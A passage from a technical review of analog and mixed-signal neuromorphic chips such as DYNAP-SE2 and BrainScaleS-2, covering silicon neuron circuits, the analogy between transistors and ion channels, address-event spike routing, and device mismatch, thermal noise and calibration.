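A complete neuron also has to fire. In the circuit that Chicca and colleagues describe, one integrator provides the membrane and its leak. As its output rises, a feedback circuit adds more and more current to the capacitor, which quickly produces a spike. A reset circuit then pulls the capacitor down and holds it there for a refractory period, during which the neuron can't fire. A second, slower integrator accumulates the neuron's spikes and subtracts current from the input, so that under steady input the neuron gradually fires less often.

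DYNAP-SE2 has two versions of the firing circuit. One fires when the membrane current passes a set threshold, and the other has a smoother, exponential upswing. Richter and colleagues measured 150 picojoules per spike for the first and 300 for the second, with neurons firing 80 times a second. The smoother version looks more like a living neuron, but it sometimes sends several pulses for a single spike, and the team considers it unsuitable for complex networks.

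Spikes travel between neurons as digital pulses that last less than a nanosecond, too short to have much effect on circuits with time constants of milliseconds. Each synapse therefore stretches an incoming pulse. The pulse makes a small capacitor charge at a limited rate, which delays the response. When the capacitor's voltage reaches a threshold, the synapse begins to deliver current, and it continues until a weak current brings the voltage back down. The capacitor can register only one spike at a time, so a second spike that arrives during the delay has no effect.

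Each synapse on DYNAP-SE2 has its own circuit for the pulse and its weight, but shares an integrator with other synapses. A neuron's 64 synapses feed four integrators, which represent branches of its dendritic tree. Synapses can share an integrator because it is nearly linear in normal operation, so its response to many inputs is approximately the sum of its responses to each one. Some synapses thus share hardware even in a chip with dedicated neuron circuits, but they use it at the same time rather than one after another.

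The 256 neurons in each core also share most of their settings, because configuring every neuron and synapse individually would take about a million parameters.

### Transistors and ion channels

In a living membrane, current flows through ion channels rather than differential pairs. These channels are proteins with a pore that lets particular ions through and a gate that opens or closes depending on the membrane voltage. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley showed that two kinds of channel are enough to produce a spike in the giant nerve fibre of a squid. Sodium channels open quickly and let positive charge in, which drives the voltage up. They then close, while slower potassium channels open and let positive charge out.

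Mead based his analogy between transistors and neurons on how their currents depend on voltage. A figure in his 1990 paper shows that the current through a transistor, the currents through ion channels, and the release of chemical transmitter at a synapse all rise exponentially with voltage over part of their range. Mead calls the transistor's curve "hauntingly similar" to the others.

The resemblance has a physical basis. In both the circuit and the neuron, a voltage changes the height of an energy barrier, as Cauwenberghs explains in the lecture slides *BENG 207 Neuromorphic Integrated Bioelectronics*. Thermal energy is spread among particles according to the Boltzmann distribution, so a linear change in the barrier's height produces an exponential change in the number of particles that cross it.

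In a transistor, the electrons that cross the barrier carry the current. In an ion channel, though, as Hynna and Boahen describe it, the barrier lies between the protein's closed and open shapes, and ions flow through the pore once the protein has changed shape.

Farquhar and Hasler (2005) note in *A Bio-Physically Inspired Silicon Neuron* that ion channels can also respond more steeply to voltage than transistors, whose current grows by at most a factor of e for each U_T of gate voltage. To imitate sodium channels, they had to amplify the membrane voltage about eightfold before applying it to the gate. They attribute the difference to ions being bosons and electrons fermions, which obey different statistics. A more likely explanation is that an opening channel moves several charges through the membrane's electric field, whereas each electron carries only one.

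Timing is a bigger problem. A transistor's gate has no slow dynamics, so its current responds almost at once. A channel's gates take time to move, and that time depends on the voltage. In Hynna and Boahen's example, the closing of sodium channels has a time constant of about 8 ms just below the firing threshold and 1 ms at the peak of a spike. They found that one transistor can't reproduce this, because a capacitor connected to it changes the barrier that is supposed to set the rate. Their solution uses eight transistors, and its capacitor voltage represents the logarithm of the fraction of open gates.

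Mead recognised some of the limits of this analogy. A single channel behaves in more complex ways than a single electron, so the analogy applies only to large populations of each. Nerve cells also store part of their state in chemical concentrations, while the state of a silicon neuron is electrical charge. The analogy therefore supports a claim about one class of electrical process, but it does not show that a transistor is a miniature ion channel.

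### Silicon neurons beside living ones

In *A silicon neuron* (1991), Mahowald and Douglas described the first well-known attempt to build a neuron from its ion currents. Their chip ran in real time. When they injected current into it, it produced the same pattern of spikes as a neocortical neuron, according to *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, which reprints both recordings.

The abstract of the 1991 paper attributes the match between circuit and neuron to the similar physics of silicon devices and membranes, but much of the match was designed. According to Farquhar and Hasler, Mahowald and Douglas started from Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which had been fitted to data from a squid, and looked for circuits whose curves had the right shape. They chose the dimensions of a transistor to make it behave more like a resistor, and they used a differential pair to produce the S-shaped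 curve of channel opening. They also kept the time constants fixed, as Hynna and Boahen point out.

Farquhar and Hasler tried to rely more on the physics. In their neuron, a single transistor represents each population of channels, and a few others control its gate. The circuit has six transistors and four capacitors, and its power supply is close to the 150 mV range of a living cell. They report that its voltages and currents correspond well to those of biological neurons in shape, size and timing.

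Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) made the most ambitious comparison in *Optimal solid state neurons*. They designed a mostly subthreshold circuit with separate parts for different ion channels and derived its equations. They then injected 60 different current waveforms into neurons in slices of rat brain, from the hippocampus and a region that controls breathing, and recorded the responses. They fitted the equations to about a second of a recording and used them to predict how the cell would respond to the rest of that waveform and to others. They report 94–97% agreement between the predicted and measured voltages.

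That figure overstates the match. It is 100% minus the typical voltage error, measured as a percentage of the full voltage range. Because a neuron spends little of its time spiking, a model can miss spikes and still score well. For a neuron that fires ten times a second, with spikes 1 ms long and 100 mV high, a model that missed every spike but got everything else right would still score about 93%.

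Abu-Hassan and colleagues also scored how many spikes coincided. These scores were much lower, at 29% and 43% in two tests on the hippocampal neuron and 71% and 56% on the respiratory one. Part of the shortfall may come from the cells, because random fluctuations shift a living neuron's spikes even when the input is repeated. The scores were 97% and 91% against a computer simulation of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which had no such fluctuations.

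The predictions for living cells also came from solving the circuit's equations in Python. The chip recordings in the main comparison come from a simpler neuron with sodium, potassium and leak currents, and they closely matched the equations. So the evidence that the analog design behaves like a particular living neuron is indirect and relies partly on an ordinary digital simulation.

Abu-Hassan and colleagues found another limit of the analogy with channels. The voltage range over which a biological gate goes from closed to open varies between types of channel, but in a simple subthreshold circuit the manufacturing process and the temperature fix it. They got around this by adding up the outputs of several differential pairs with different thresholds, and needed nine pairs to match one potassium channel.

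### The BrainScaleS-2 neuron

The designers of BrainScaleS-2 aimed at a set of equations instead of individual ion channels. The adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire model, or AdEx, has two continuous variables, the membrane voltage V and an adaptation current w:

C dV/dt = g (V_rest − V) + g Δ e^((V − V_T)/Δ) − w + I

τ_w dw/dt = a (V − V_rest) − w

When the neuron spikes, V drops to a reset value and w jumps by an amount b. The first DYNAP chip is also based on AdEx, according to *Spatiotemporal Pattern Recognition in Single Mixed-Signal VLSI Neurons with Heterogeneous Dynamic Synapses* (2021), but the Heidelberg circuits follow the equations more literally. *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon* (Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues, 2022) describes the Heidelberg circuits block by block.

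| Term | What it does in the model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| C dV/dt | Stores charge on the membrane | Capacitor of up to about 2.5 pF |
| g (V_rest − V) | Pulls the voltage back to rest | Amplifier with an output current proportional to a voltage difference |
| g Δ e^((V − V_T)/Δ) | Produces the sharp upswing of a spike | One subthreshold transistor, with an amplifier to drive it |
| −w | Makes the neuron less excitable after it has been active | Second capacitor, with amplifiers to charge it and read it out |
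| I | Brings in current from synapses or an experimenter | Synaptic input circuits and a current source |

The exponential term is negligible while V is well below V_T. Close to V_T, it grows by a factor of e for every Δ increase in V, soon exceeds the leak and drives the voltage up rapidly. A comparator then registers the spike and triggers the reset. The comparator's exact threshold has little effect on the neuron's behaviour, according to *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, presumably because the voltage is already rising fast.

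The adaptation current, w, adds a slower process. The parameter a makes w follow the voltage, and b makes w build up with every spike. With suitable values, the neuron's firing slows down under a steady input or occurs in bursts.

Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, explain that a synapse produces a current pulse of about 4 nanoseconds, with a height proportional to the synapse's weight, on a wire that serves a column of 256 synapses. The wire's own capacitance stores the charge, which then drains away through transistors that act as a resistor. The designers use this capacitance, normally unwanted in a long wire, to give the synaptic current its exponential decay.

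The chip's 512 neuron circuits usually run a thousand times faster than biological neurons, so 1 ms on the chip represents a second of biological time. Huhle, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used this speed-up in the experiments in *Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware through data embedding and simulation-based inference*. Billaudelle and colleagues could vary the membrane time constant from 0.6 to 915 microseconds, equivalent to 0.6 to 915 ms in a living neuron. Unlike the neurons on DYNAP, each circuit has its own settings for 16 currents, 8 voltages and a few digital switches.

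To test the circuits, Billaudelle and colleagues took firing patterns that theorists had produced with the AdEx model and calibrated 128 neurons to reproduce them. All the patterns were responses to a current that switches on and stays constant. Depending on the pattern, the neuron gradually slowed down, sped up after a delay, fired a burst followed by single spikes, kept bursting, or fired briefly and then fell silent. All 128 neurons reproduced the patterns, with slight deviations in the times and numbers of spikes. With only a few exceptions, the researchers used the published parameters rather than searching for settings that reproduced the patterns.

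However, the result depends heavily on those settings. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, about 98% of randomly chosen settings made a neuron either stay silent or fire more than 40 times in a 1.6 ms recording. The test also compares the chip with a model, so it shows that the circuits follow the AdEx equations well but not how closely they resemble a living cell.

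BrainScaleS-2 is not a subthreshold design in the way that DYNAP is. Billaudelle and colleagues mention subthreshold operation, or weak inversion, only for the transistor that produces the exponential term and for those that act as the synaptic resistor. Most of the neuron consists of amplifiers designed to keep current proportional to voltage over a wide range, and they don't specify the operating regime of the amplifiers' transistors.

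The Heidelberg group chose to represent BrainScaleS-2's membrane voltage by an actual voltage and built linear circuits around it. They also represent the adaptation current by a voltage, while the DYNAP neuron represents both variables by currents. Speed alone doesn't explain the difference, because a log-domain integrator with BrainScaleS-2's capacitor and a time constant of 20 microseconds would need a drain current of about 4.6 nanoamperes, which a subthreshold transistor can supply.

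## Where the analog part of a mixed-signal chip ends

In DYNAP-SE2 and BrainScaleS-2, membrane voltages and synaptic currents are analog, but nearly everything that passes between neurons is digital. A spike leaves the sending neuron as a short string of bits and becomes a current only at the receiving synapse. The size of that current depends on a number stored in digital memory.

### Spikes as addresses

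A neuron in the cortex sends its spikes to about 10,000 others on average, and a flat chip has no room for so many separate wires. Moradi and colleagues describe address-event representation, which most neuromorphic chips use to solve this problem. Each neuron has a binary number as its address, and when it fires, digital circuits send that address along wires that many neurons share.

The address doesn't encode the height or shape of the spike, which either happens or doesn't. Heinemann and Schemmel (2026), in *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*, write that a spike "carries no payload" and that its information lies in its timing. Often the packet has no timestamp either. It is sent as soon as the neuron fires, so its arrival time indicates when the neuron fired. The interval between two spikes can take any value unless a circuit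 along the way rounds the timing.

Neurons can share wires because the wires are much faster than the neurons. On the first DYNAP chip, broadcasting a spike to all the neurons in a core takes 27 nanoseconds. A neuron that fires 100 times a second is silent for 10 ms between spikes, about 370,000 times as long.

TrueNorth and Loihi also send spikes as addressed packets, but on those chips a spike's exact arrival time within a time step has no effect. Address events can therefore be used with both continuous and stepped timing.

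### One spike through DYNAP-SE2

Richter and colleagues describe each stage of a spike's path, from the membrane of one neuron to the membrane of another:

1. The current that represents the membrane voltage rises past a threshold. Positive feedback then drives it to its maximum almost at once. Up to this point, everything is analog.
2. The neuron sends a request signal to a digital encoder. The encoder's reply triggers the reset, so the neuron's own pulse lasts only until the reply comes, which can take as little as a few nanoseconds.
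3. The router reads up to four entries from a small memory that belongs to the neuron and sends each one as a 24-bit word. Eleven of the bits form a tag. The others give the format, the distance to the target chip in two directions, and the cores that should receive the spike.
4. The target core broadcasts the tag to all its 16,384 synapses. Each synapse compares it with an 11-bit tag in its own memory.
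5. A synapse with a matching tag produces a current pulse. Four stored bits set the weight, and each bit switches one fixed current on or off. Here the signal becomes analog again.
6. One of the receiving neuron's four integrators smooths the pulse and passes the resulting current to the membrane.

Inside the target core, the tag is the only thing that identifies a spike. If two neurons use the same tag, the receiving neurons can't distinguish between them. Users can give several neurons the same tag so that they share one synapse.

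DYNAP-SE2 doesn't round spike times anywhere on this path, because neither the encoder nor the router has a clock. But when two spikes reach a junction together, one goes first and delays the other.

Richter and colleagues write that information can enter and leave a neuron only as digital spikes, but an optional grid of transistors on their own chip is an exception. The transistors act as resistors between neighbouring neurons, so when the grid is on, an input to one neuron also raises the membrane voltages of its neighbours without any packet passing between them.

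Much of a mixed-signal chip's area and energy goes to its digital part. On the first DYNAP chip, neuron and synapse circuits occupied 23% of the core area and memory 32%. Moradi and colleagues measured 260 picojoules for generating a spike and 2,200 for broadcasting it within one core.

### One spike through BrainScaleS-2

A spike's path through BrainScaleS-2 also begins with a threshold, but clocks control most of the later steps. Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) explain in *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* that a digital circuit beside the neuron latches the spike, holding a 1 until another circuit has read it. A priority encoder then puts the addresses of firing neurons on an output bus one at a time. According to Schemmel and colleagues, each encoder serves up to 64 neuron circuits and runs on a 125 MHz clock, so spikes leave at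 multiples of 8 nanoseconds.

The chip rounds spike times at this point. At a thousand times biological speed, the neuron from the worked example first fires after 27.726 microseconds. If the clock and the input start together, the next clock tick comes at 27.728 microseconds, so the spike leaves 2 nanoseconds late, or 2 microseconds in biological time. The rounding error is at most 8 microseconds in biological time, compared with up to 1 millisecond on a digital chip with a 1-millisecond step. A spike can take longer to leave if other neurons in its group fire at the same moment.

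This rounding also differs in kind from Loihi's. On BrainScaleS-2, the clock affects when the spike leaves, while the membrane voltage keeps changing between ticks. The clock still has some influence on the voltage, because the same digital circuit times the refractory period and so affects when the voltage starts to rise again.

A router passes the address on to the synapses. One line carries the spikes of up to 64 sending neurons to a whole row of synapses, at most one spike every 8 nanoseconds. Each synapse compares the incoming 6-bit address with the one in its memory. If they match, a converter turns the synapse's 6-bit weight, a whole number from 0 to 63, into a current pulse of proportional height.

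On an early prototype, every spike had to leave the chip to reach another neuron. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* describes how spikes went to a separate programmable chip, which gave them new addresses and sent them back. The current version has its own router, so only spikes for other BrainScaleS-2 chips have to leave the chip. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between chips, equivalent to about a millisecond in biology. The delays varied by up to roughly 15%.

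Heinemann and Schemmel have designed a faster network, which they tested in simulation. It checks configuration data for errors and resends damaged data, but it does neither for spikes. A resent spike would arrive late, which is itself an error. The risk is small because, at the link's expected error rate of one bit in 10 billion, about two spikes in a billion would arrive with a wrong address.

### Digital settings and learning rules

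The analog circuits also get their settings from digital memory. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* describes how BrainScaleS-2 derives each of a neuron's adjustable currents and voltages from a whole number between 0 and 1,022. The constants in the neuron's equation are therefore limited to a fixed set of values, although its membrane voltage varies continuously.

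Learning takes place even further from the analog core. The BrainScaleS-2 chip has two embedded processors that calculate changes to the weights, and some learning rules are differential equations. *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity* (Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2022) states that "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs, which is a fair description of the neurons but not necessarily of the learning.

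*Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* models a synapse whose weight depends on the concentration of calcium, which jumps with each spike and then decays. The neuron's analog adaptation circuit represented the calcium. A processor sampled that signal at regular intervals and solved the equations for the weight in integer arithmetic, with stochastic rounding. An earlier software version used steps of 0.2 ms, or 0.2 microseconds at the chip's speed, which were too short for the processor to keep up with. The team found that steps of up to 100 microseconds still gave the expected behaviour, though steps under 50 microseconds were better.

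In a single model on BrainScaleS-2, calcium changes continuously while the weight changes in steps, much as a voltage does on Loihi. Anyone who says the whole network has continuous dynamics has to exclude learning rules that change weights in steps.

### Three questions instead of one

Researchers divide up neuromorphic chips in different ways. The 2026 review *Event-Based Vision at the Edge* draws the main line between neurons that are circuits and neurons that are software. This groups TrueNorth with BrainScaleS-2 and puts SpiNNaker on the other side. Moradi and colleagues list separately whether neurons are digital and whether they take turns on shared hardware. Three questions capture most of what "digital versus analog" runs together:

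- Is the neuron's state continuous, or does the circuit hold it to a fixed set of values?
- Does the state change continuously or in steps?
- Does the neuron have its own circuit or share one?

| Chip or design | Neuron's state | How it changes | Neuron circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth, Loihi, Loihi 2 | Discrete | In regular time steps | Shared in turn |
| SpiNNaker, SpiNNaker2 | Discrete | In regular time steps | Shared processor |
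| µBrain | Discrete | In steps, when spikes arrive | Dedicated |
| DYNAP-SE, DYNAP-SE2 | Continuous | Continuously | Dedicated, with integrators shared among synapses |
| BrainScaleS-2, spiking | Continuous | Continuously | Dedicated |
| Neurogrid | Continuous | Continuously | Dedicated, with dendrites shared among neighbours |
| Switched-capacitor neuron | Continuous | In regular time steps | Dedicated or shared |
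| Integrate-and-fire array with a common circuit | Continuous | In steps, when spikes arrive | Own capacitor, other parts shared in turn |
| BrainScaleS-2, matrix mode | Continuous | In steps | Reusable for many neurons |

The answers usually go together because a digital circuit can keep one neuron's state as a stored number while it updates other neurons, whereas the voltage on a capacitor keeps changing. Müller, Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*, note that the dynamics of BrainScaleS-2 can't be interrupted or repeated exactly, and compare using the chip to running a physical experiment in a laboratory.

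Switched-capacitor neurons store the membrane voltage as charge but change it only when a clock opens and closes switches. Suppose the clock briefly connects the membrane capacitor to an empty capacitor one nineteenth its size. The charge spreads over both, and the membrane keeps 95% of its voltage. The clock then empties the small capacitor and adds enough charge to the membrane to raise its voltage by 1 mV. If this happens once per millisecond of model time, the voltage goes through 1, 1.95, 2.85 mV and so on.

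Euler's method gives these same values for the worked example with a 1 ms step, so an ideal switched-capacitor neuron would have the same error as Euler's method without doing arithmetic on numbers.

BrainScaleS-2 can switch between categories. In the matrix mode that Schemmel and colleagues describe, the neurons don't spike. Users turn off the leak, and the membrane adds up its inputs over a fixed interval. A converter then measures the voltage, and a processor resets the neuron. Because the capacitor doesn't have to hold anything after the measurement, the same circuit can then represent another neuron, and only the external memory limits the network's size. The capacitor is the same in either mode, so the classification depends on how people use a chip as well as on how it is built.

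In some integrate-and-fire arrays, neurons share only part of their circuitry. Each neuron stores its state as charge on its own capacitor, but a common analog circuit changes that charge. When a spike arrives for a neuron, switches connect its capacitor to the common circuit, which adds or removes charge and checks the threshold. The circuit serves one neuron at a time.

In other chips, several neurons or synapses use the same circuit at the same time. Neurogrid, a Stanford system, has analog neurons whose dendrites form a common network, so an input at one point spreads to nearby neurons and weakens with distance. DYNAP-SE2 has an optional grid that works similarly. On the first DYNAP chip, each neuron stores 64 addresses but has only four synapse circuits, one for each type of synapse. Synapses of the same type also share a weight setting, and the circuit does not record how much each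 one contributed after their currents merge.

µBrain shows that a digital neuron can have a circuit of its own. Stuijt, Sifalakis and colleagues (2021), in *μBrain*, describe a chip that classifies hand gestures from radar signals on 70 microwatts. Each neuron is a separate digital accumulator that adds the weights of incoming spikes and fires when the total overflows. There is no global clock or regular time step, so an update can happen at any moment. Without input the total stays exactly as it was, and users who want a leak have to supply a periodic signal from outside.

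The only logically impossible pairing is a discrete state that changes continuously, because a state with a fixed set of values has to jump between them. The jumps can happen at any time, as they do in µBrain. µBrain has dedicated hardware but, unlike Neurogrid, lacks a continuously changing state. Whether it meets the requirements for some further property, such as consciousness, therefore depends on which of these features matters for that property.

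### Digital gates as analog circuits

Every digital gate is physically an analog circuit, which is one objection to any such classification. The simplest gate, an inverter, turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Its output voltage is a smooth function of its input voltage, and whenever it switches, the output passes through every voltage between the two levels.

The inverter is digital because that function is nearly flat when the input is close to either end of the range and steep in the middle. Suppose a chip represents 0 as 0 V and 1 as 1 V, and its gates shrink small errors tenfold. If interference raises a 0 to 0.1 V, the inverter outputs 0.99 V instead of 1 V. A second inverter that receives this 0.99 V outputs 0.001 V instead of 0 V. Engineers call this shrinking of errors signal restoration. Only an error large enough to push the input past the steep middle can change the bit.

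Analog copying doesn't correct errors as digital copying does. If each copy of a voltage adds an independent random error of 1%, the typical error after 100 successive copies is 10%. TrueNorth, a digital chip, reads every neuron's voltage from memory and writes it back a thousand times a second, or 86 million times a day. Digital restoration keeps these transfers from degrading the stored number, which makes virtual neurons practical.

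Digital gates restore a signal by discarding small voltage differences. Inputs of 0.05 V and 0.1 V both count as 0, and after a few gates the output is practically the same for either. On an analog membrane, small differences can change when the neuron fires. In the worked example, an extra 0.1 mV when the voltage is at 10 mV makes the neuron fire about 0.2 ms earlier.

Digital circuits must also avoid responding to voltages between those that represent 0 and 1. Clocked circuits wait for a clock tick, by which time the signals have settled. The clockless routers on the DYNAP chips use two wires for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. The next circuit responds only after one of the wires has risen, so a bit that is still arriving has no effect.

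The continuous physics of Loihi's transistors therefore doesn't make the model's voltage continuous. The same reasoning applies to the opposite objection, that an analog state is really discrete because charge comes in whole electrons. One electron changes the voltage on DYNAP-SE2's membrane capacitor by about 20 nanovolts, but the circuit has no mechanism that returns the voltage to a permitted level after a disturbance.

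Analog neurons contain some signal restoration, mainly where a spike begins. DYNAP-SE2's standard firing circuit uses positive feedback to turn a gradual rise into a clean pulse. Similar feedback ends the refractory period by quickly emptying the timing capacitor once it has drained to about a quarter of the supply voltage. The chip's exponential neuron, which sometimes sends several pulses for one spike, uses a simpler timing circuit without this feedback.

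Digital parts sometimes depend on analog timing. When two spikes reach a DYNAP router at almost the same time, tiny physical differences determine which goes first, and Moradi and colleagues call the circuit that merges them non-deterministic. µBrain uses a small analog circuit to pace its updates. A current charges a capacitor until a transistor starts to conduct, much as in an integrate-and-fire neuron. But the capacitor's voltage doesn't represent anything in the model, and Stuijt and colleagues note that the charging delay needs no precise tuning as long as it stays within safe limits.

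## Device mismatch, thermal noise and variability

Two analog neurons with the same design and settings still behave differently, and a single neuron responds slightly differently each time, for three separate reasons. Device mismatch is the fixed difference between circuits left by manufacturing. Thermal noise is random moment-to-moment fluctuation. Drift is a gradual change in a circuit's behaviour as the chip warms up or cools down.

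Repeated measurements can separate mismatch from noise. If a neuron receives the same input a hundred times, its average error reflects mismatch, and the scatter around that average reflects noise. A longer recording therefore averages out noise but not mismatch.

### Mismatch and transistor size

A transistor's threshold voltage depends partly on impurity atoms that manufacturers add to the silicon under its gate. The number of atoms varies randomly. A region that should contain N of them is typically off by about √N, a relative error of 1/√N, so the error is smaller in a larger transistor. According to Pelgrom's law, the threshold voltages of transistors designed to be identical have a spread (standard deviation) of

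σ = A/√(WL)

where W and L are the width and length of the gate and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. *Exploiting Inherent Error-Resiliency of Neuromorphic Computing to achieve Extreme Energy-Efficiency* (2018) gives the formula with a further term for the distance between two transistors, which a symmetrical layout can nearly eliminate. If a gate of one square micrometre has a spread of 5 mV, halving the spread takes four times the area.

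In subthreshold operation, a 5 mV voltage shift changes the current by about 13.5%. The current is proportional to e^(κV/U_T), so a small shift ΔV changes it by a fraction of about κΔV/U_T, which is 0.7 × 5/26 = 0.135 for κ = 0.7 and U_T = 26 mV. With the gate half a volt above threshold, where current grows roughly as the square of that excess voltage, the same shift would change the current by only about 2%. To reduce the subthreshold spread to 1% through size alone, a designer would need about 180 times the area.

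In DYNAP's integrator, the leak current sets the time constant, so a 13.5% spread in one produces about the same spread in the other. If the neuron in the worked example has τ = 22.7 ms instead of 20 ms, and the input still drives its voltage toward 20 mV, it fires after 22.7 ln 4 = 31.5 ms instead of 27.7 ms, or 3.8 ms late. Loihi's update rule with a 1 ms step is only 0.3 ms late. An analog chip can therefore follow the intended equation less accurately than a digital one, even though its voltage changes continuously.

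The neuron can also fire early. If the input current is fixed and only the leak is weaker, the voltage rises toward 22.7 mV instead of 20 mV, and the neuron fires at 24.5 ms.

Designers use larger transistors where mismatch does the most harm. In the 28-nanometre neuron of *Scaling mixed-signal neuromorphic processors to 28 nm FD-SOI technologies* (2019), transistors that carry small currents have gates 100 or 200 nanometres long, and the most critical ones have gates up to 500 nanometres long. Larger currents also help. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* simulated 200 randomly varied copies of its neuron. At picoampere currents, mismatch mixed up the firing patterns and widened the range of firing frequencies. Nanoampere currents made the neuron much more reliable but used more energy.

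### Thermal noise

Heat keeps the charges in a circuit moving at random, so the voltage on a capacitor never settles completely. On average, this motion stores an energy of kT/2 on the capacitor, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A capacitor at voltage v stores Cv²/2. Setting the two equal gives the typical size of the fluctuation:

v = √(kT/C)

For a 1 pF capacitor at 300 K, about room temperature, the thermal noise is 64 microvolts. The leak resistance doesn't affect this value, because a higher resistance makes more noise but also narrows the range of frequencies the circuit responds to, and the two effects cancel.

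The formula gives 41 microvolts for BrainScaleS-2's largest membrane capacitance of 2.47 pF and 23 microvolts for DYNAP-SE2's 7.72 pF. The chips' neuron circuits are noisier than this because their transistors and amplifiers add noise. Still, 64 microvolts is about 1/80 of the 5 mV mismatch.

Near the threshold, the voltage in the worked example rises by 0.25 mV per millisecond, so an error of 64 microvolts shifts the spike by about 0.26 ms. Silicon neurons usually have larger voltage swings than living ones. If a chip scales the example's 15 mV up to 300 mV, the same error shifts the spike by only about 0.013 ms.

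Small shifts caused by noise can add up, and noise matters most when a neuron is close to its firing threshold. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* reports experiments that repeated the same input on one BrainScaleS-2 neuron and kept its settings fixed across runs. The recordings matched closely at first, but their spike times drifted apart as the runs went on. With one group of settings that normally produced a spike, the neuron stayed silent in 4 of 100 runs. With another, it fired once in 24 runs and twice in the other 76.

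### Drift with temperature

The time constant of DYNAP's integrator, C U_T/(κ I_τ), is proportional to absolute temperature if the leak current stays constant, so warming the chip by ten degrees from room temperature would lengthen the time constant by about 3%. If the gate voltage stayed constant instead, the leak current would change by much more than that, because a transistor's threshold voltage typically falls by around 1 mV per degree.

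Circuit design can reduce these effects. DYNAP-SE generates its settings with temperature-compensated circuits. The network in *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) passes numbers through current mirrors, which copy a current from one transistor to another. Temperature affects both transistors alike, so the copied value hardly changes.

Summ, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Noise*, tested drift on BrainScaleS-2 in its non-spiking matrix mode. They warmed the chip with a heat gun from about 40 °C to 90 °C over six minutes, let it cool for ten, and compared its results with exact calculations every ten seconds. At 40 °C, random noise was the main source of error for most neurons, though a few had much larger fixed errors. As the chip warmed, the fixed errors changed by different amounts and in different directions, and one neuron that had started with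 a large error became more accurate.

Heat weakened both the signal and the noise, but it weakened the signal more. Most of the extra error came from heat changing the neurons' fixed errors. These changes were highly predictable, so a more detailed model of each chip might correct for them.

### Calibration and measured spread

To calibrate a chip, engineers measure each circuit and look for digital settings that bring its behaviour close to a target. This works well on BrainScaleS-2, where every neuron has its own settings. Schemmel and colleagues treat calibration as a design requirement and simulate it on randomly varied circuits to check that a real chip's settings will have enough range to correct its mismatch.

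In *Accelerated Physical Emulation of Bayesian Inference in Spiking Neural Networks*, Kungl, Schmitt and colleagues (2019) recorded how the membranes of 100 neurons on the first-generation BrainScaleS system responded to an incoming spike, before and after calibration. They averaged each neuron's response over 375 spikes to remove noise. Calibration brought the time constants close to the 8 ms target. The response heights moved closer to their 3 mV target on average but still varied widely.

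BrainScaleS-2 does better. In *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Weis, Spilger and colleagues (2020) found that the strength of synaptic inputs differed by up to a factor of four before calibration, and they equalised it to within 7%. Billaudelle and colleagues calibrated 128 neurons for time constants spanning a hundredfold range, and the intervals between spikes closely matched the model's predictions.

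On DYNAP-SE, the 256 neurons in a core share their settings, so users can't correct each one separately. Zendrikov, Solinas and Indiveri measured how much the neurons in a core differ (*Brain-inspired methods for achieving robust computation in heterogeneous mixed-signal neuromorphic processing systems*, 2023). The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Property on DYNAP-SE | Spread |
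|---|---|
| Membrane time constant | 18% |
| Refractory period | 8% |
| Synaptic time constant | 7–10% |
| Synaptic weight | 14–30% |
| Time to first spike | 9% |

If the spread in the membrane time constant came entirely from one leak transistor, it would correspond to a threshold spread of nearly 7 mV, so the 5 mV example is realistic. A 9% spread in the time to first spike would be about 2.5 ms in the worked example.

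### Computing with mismatched neurons

Users can also average over many neurons. Zendrikov and colleagues sent the same regular spikes to 256 neurons and compared the average firing rates of groups of different sizes. The spread between groups shrank roughly as 1/√N with group size N, so groups of 16 had about a quarter of the spread of single neurons.

They estimate that 8 to 16 neurons, observed for 100 to 200 ms, can represent a value with a precision of about 8 bits. That seems optimistic. If single neurons differ by 10%, the averages of groups of 16 still differ by 2.5%, which limits them to about 40 distinguishable levels, or a little over 5 bits.

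Besides allowing averaging, a population benefits from mismatch because its neurons fire at different times even when they receive the same input. Identical neurons would all fire together, and the group would carry little more information than one neuron. In an experiment with 16 mismatched neurons, none could fire faster than about 40 times a second, but their average followed the details of an irregular input of about 100 spikes a second.

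Zendrikov and colleagues also connected groups of neurons so that neighbours excited each other and a shared inhibitory group reduced the activity of them all. When the network received two peaks of input, at 100 and 70 spikes a second, it kept the stronger and almost completely suppressed the weaker. The researchers used the same network to restore signals after silencing 30% of the inputs or adding 20% random distortion. The network removes small errors as a logic gate does, but through the activity of many imprecise neurons.

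Training can compensate for much of the remaining mismatch. In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (Haag, Metzner and colleagues, 2026), the network ran on DYNAP-SE while an ordinary computer calculated its weight updates. A group of ten neurons on the chip represented each neuron in the model. The chip reached 67% accuracy on a three-category task, compared with 63% in simulation and 66% for a conventional single-layer network. This suggests that mismatch did little harm, but only on a task where such small networks do poorly anyway. In simulations of the same learning method in *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026), mismatch of up to 20% barely affected the final error.

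*Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* trained a neural network on 600,000 recordings from BrainScaleS-2 to estimate which values of seven settings are likely to reproduce a new voltage recording. In most cases, the suggested settings gave spikes and voltages similar to those in the recording. Some estimates appeared to be biased, and thermal and other noise rules out an exact match every time.

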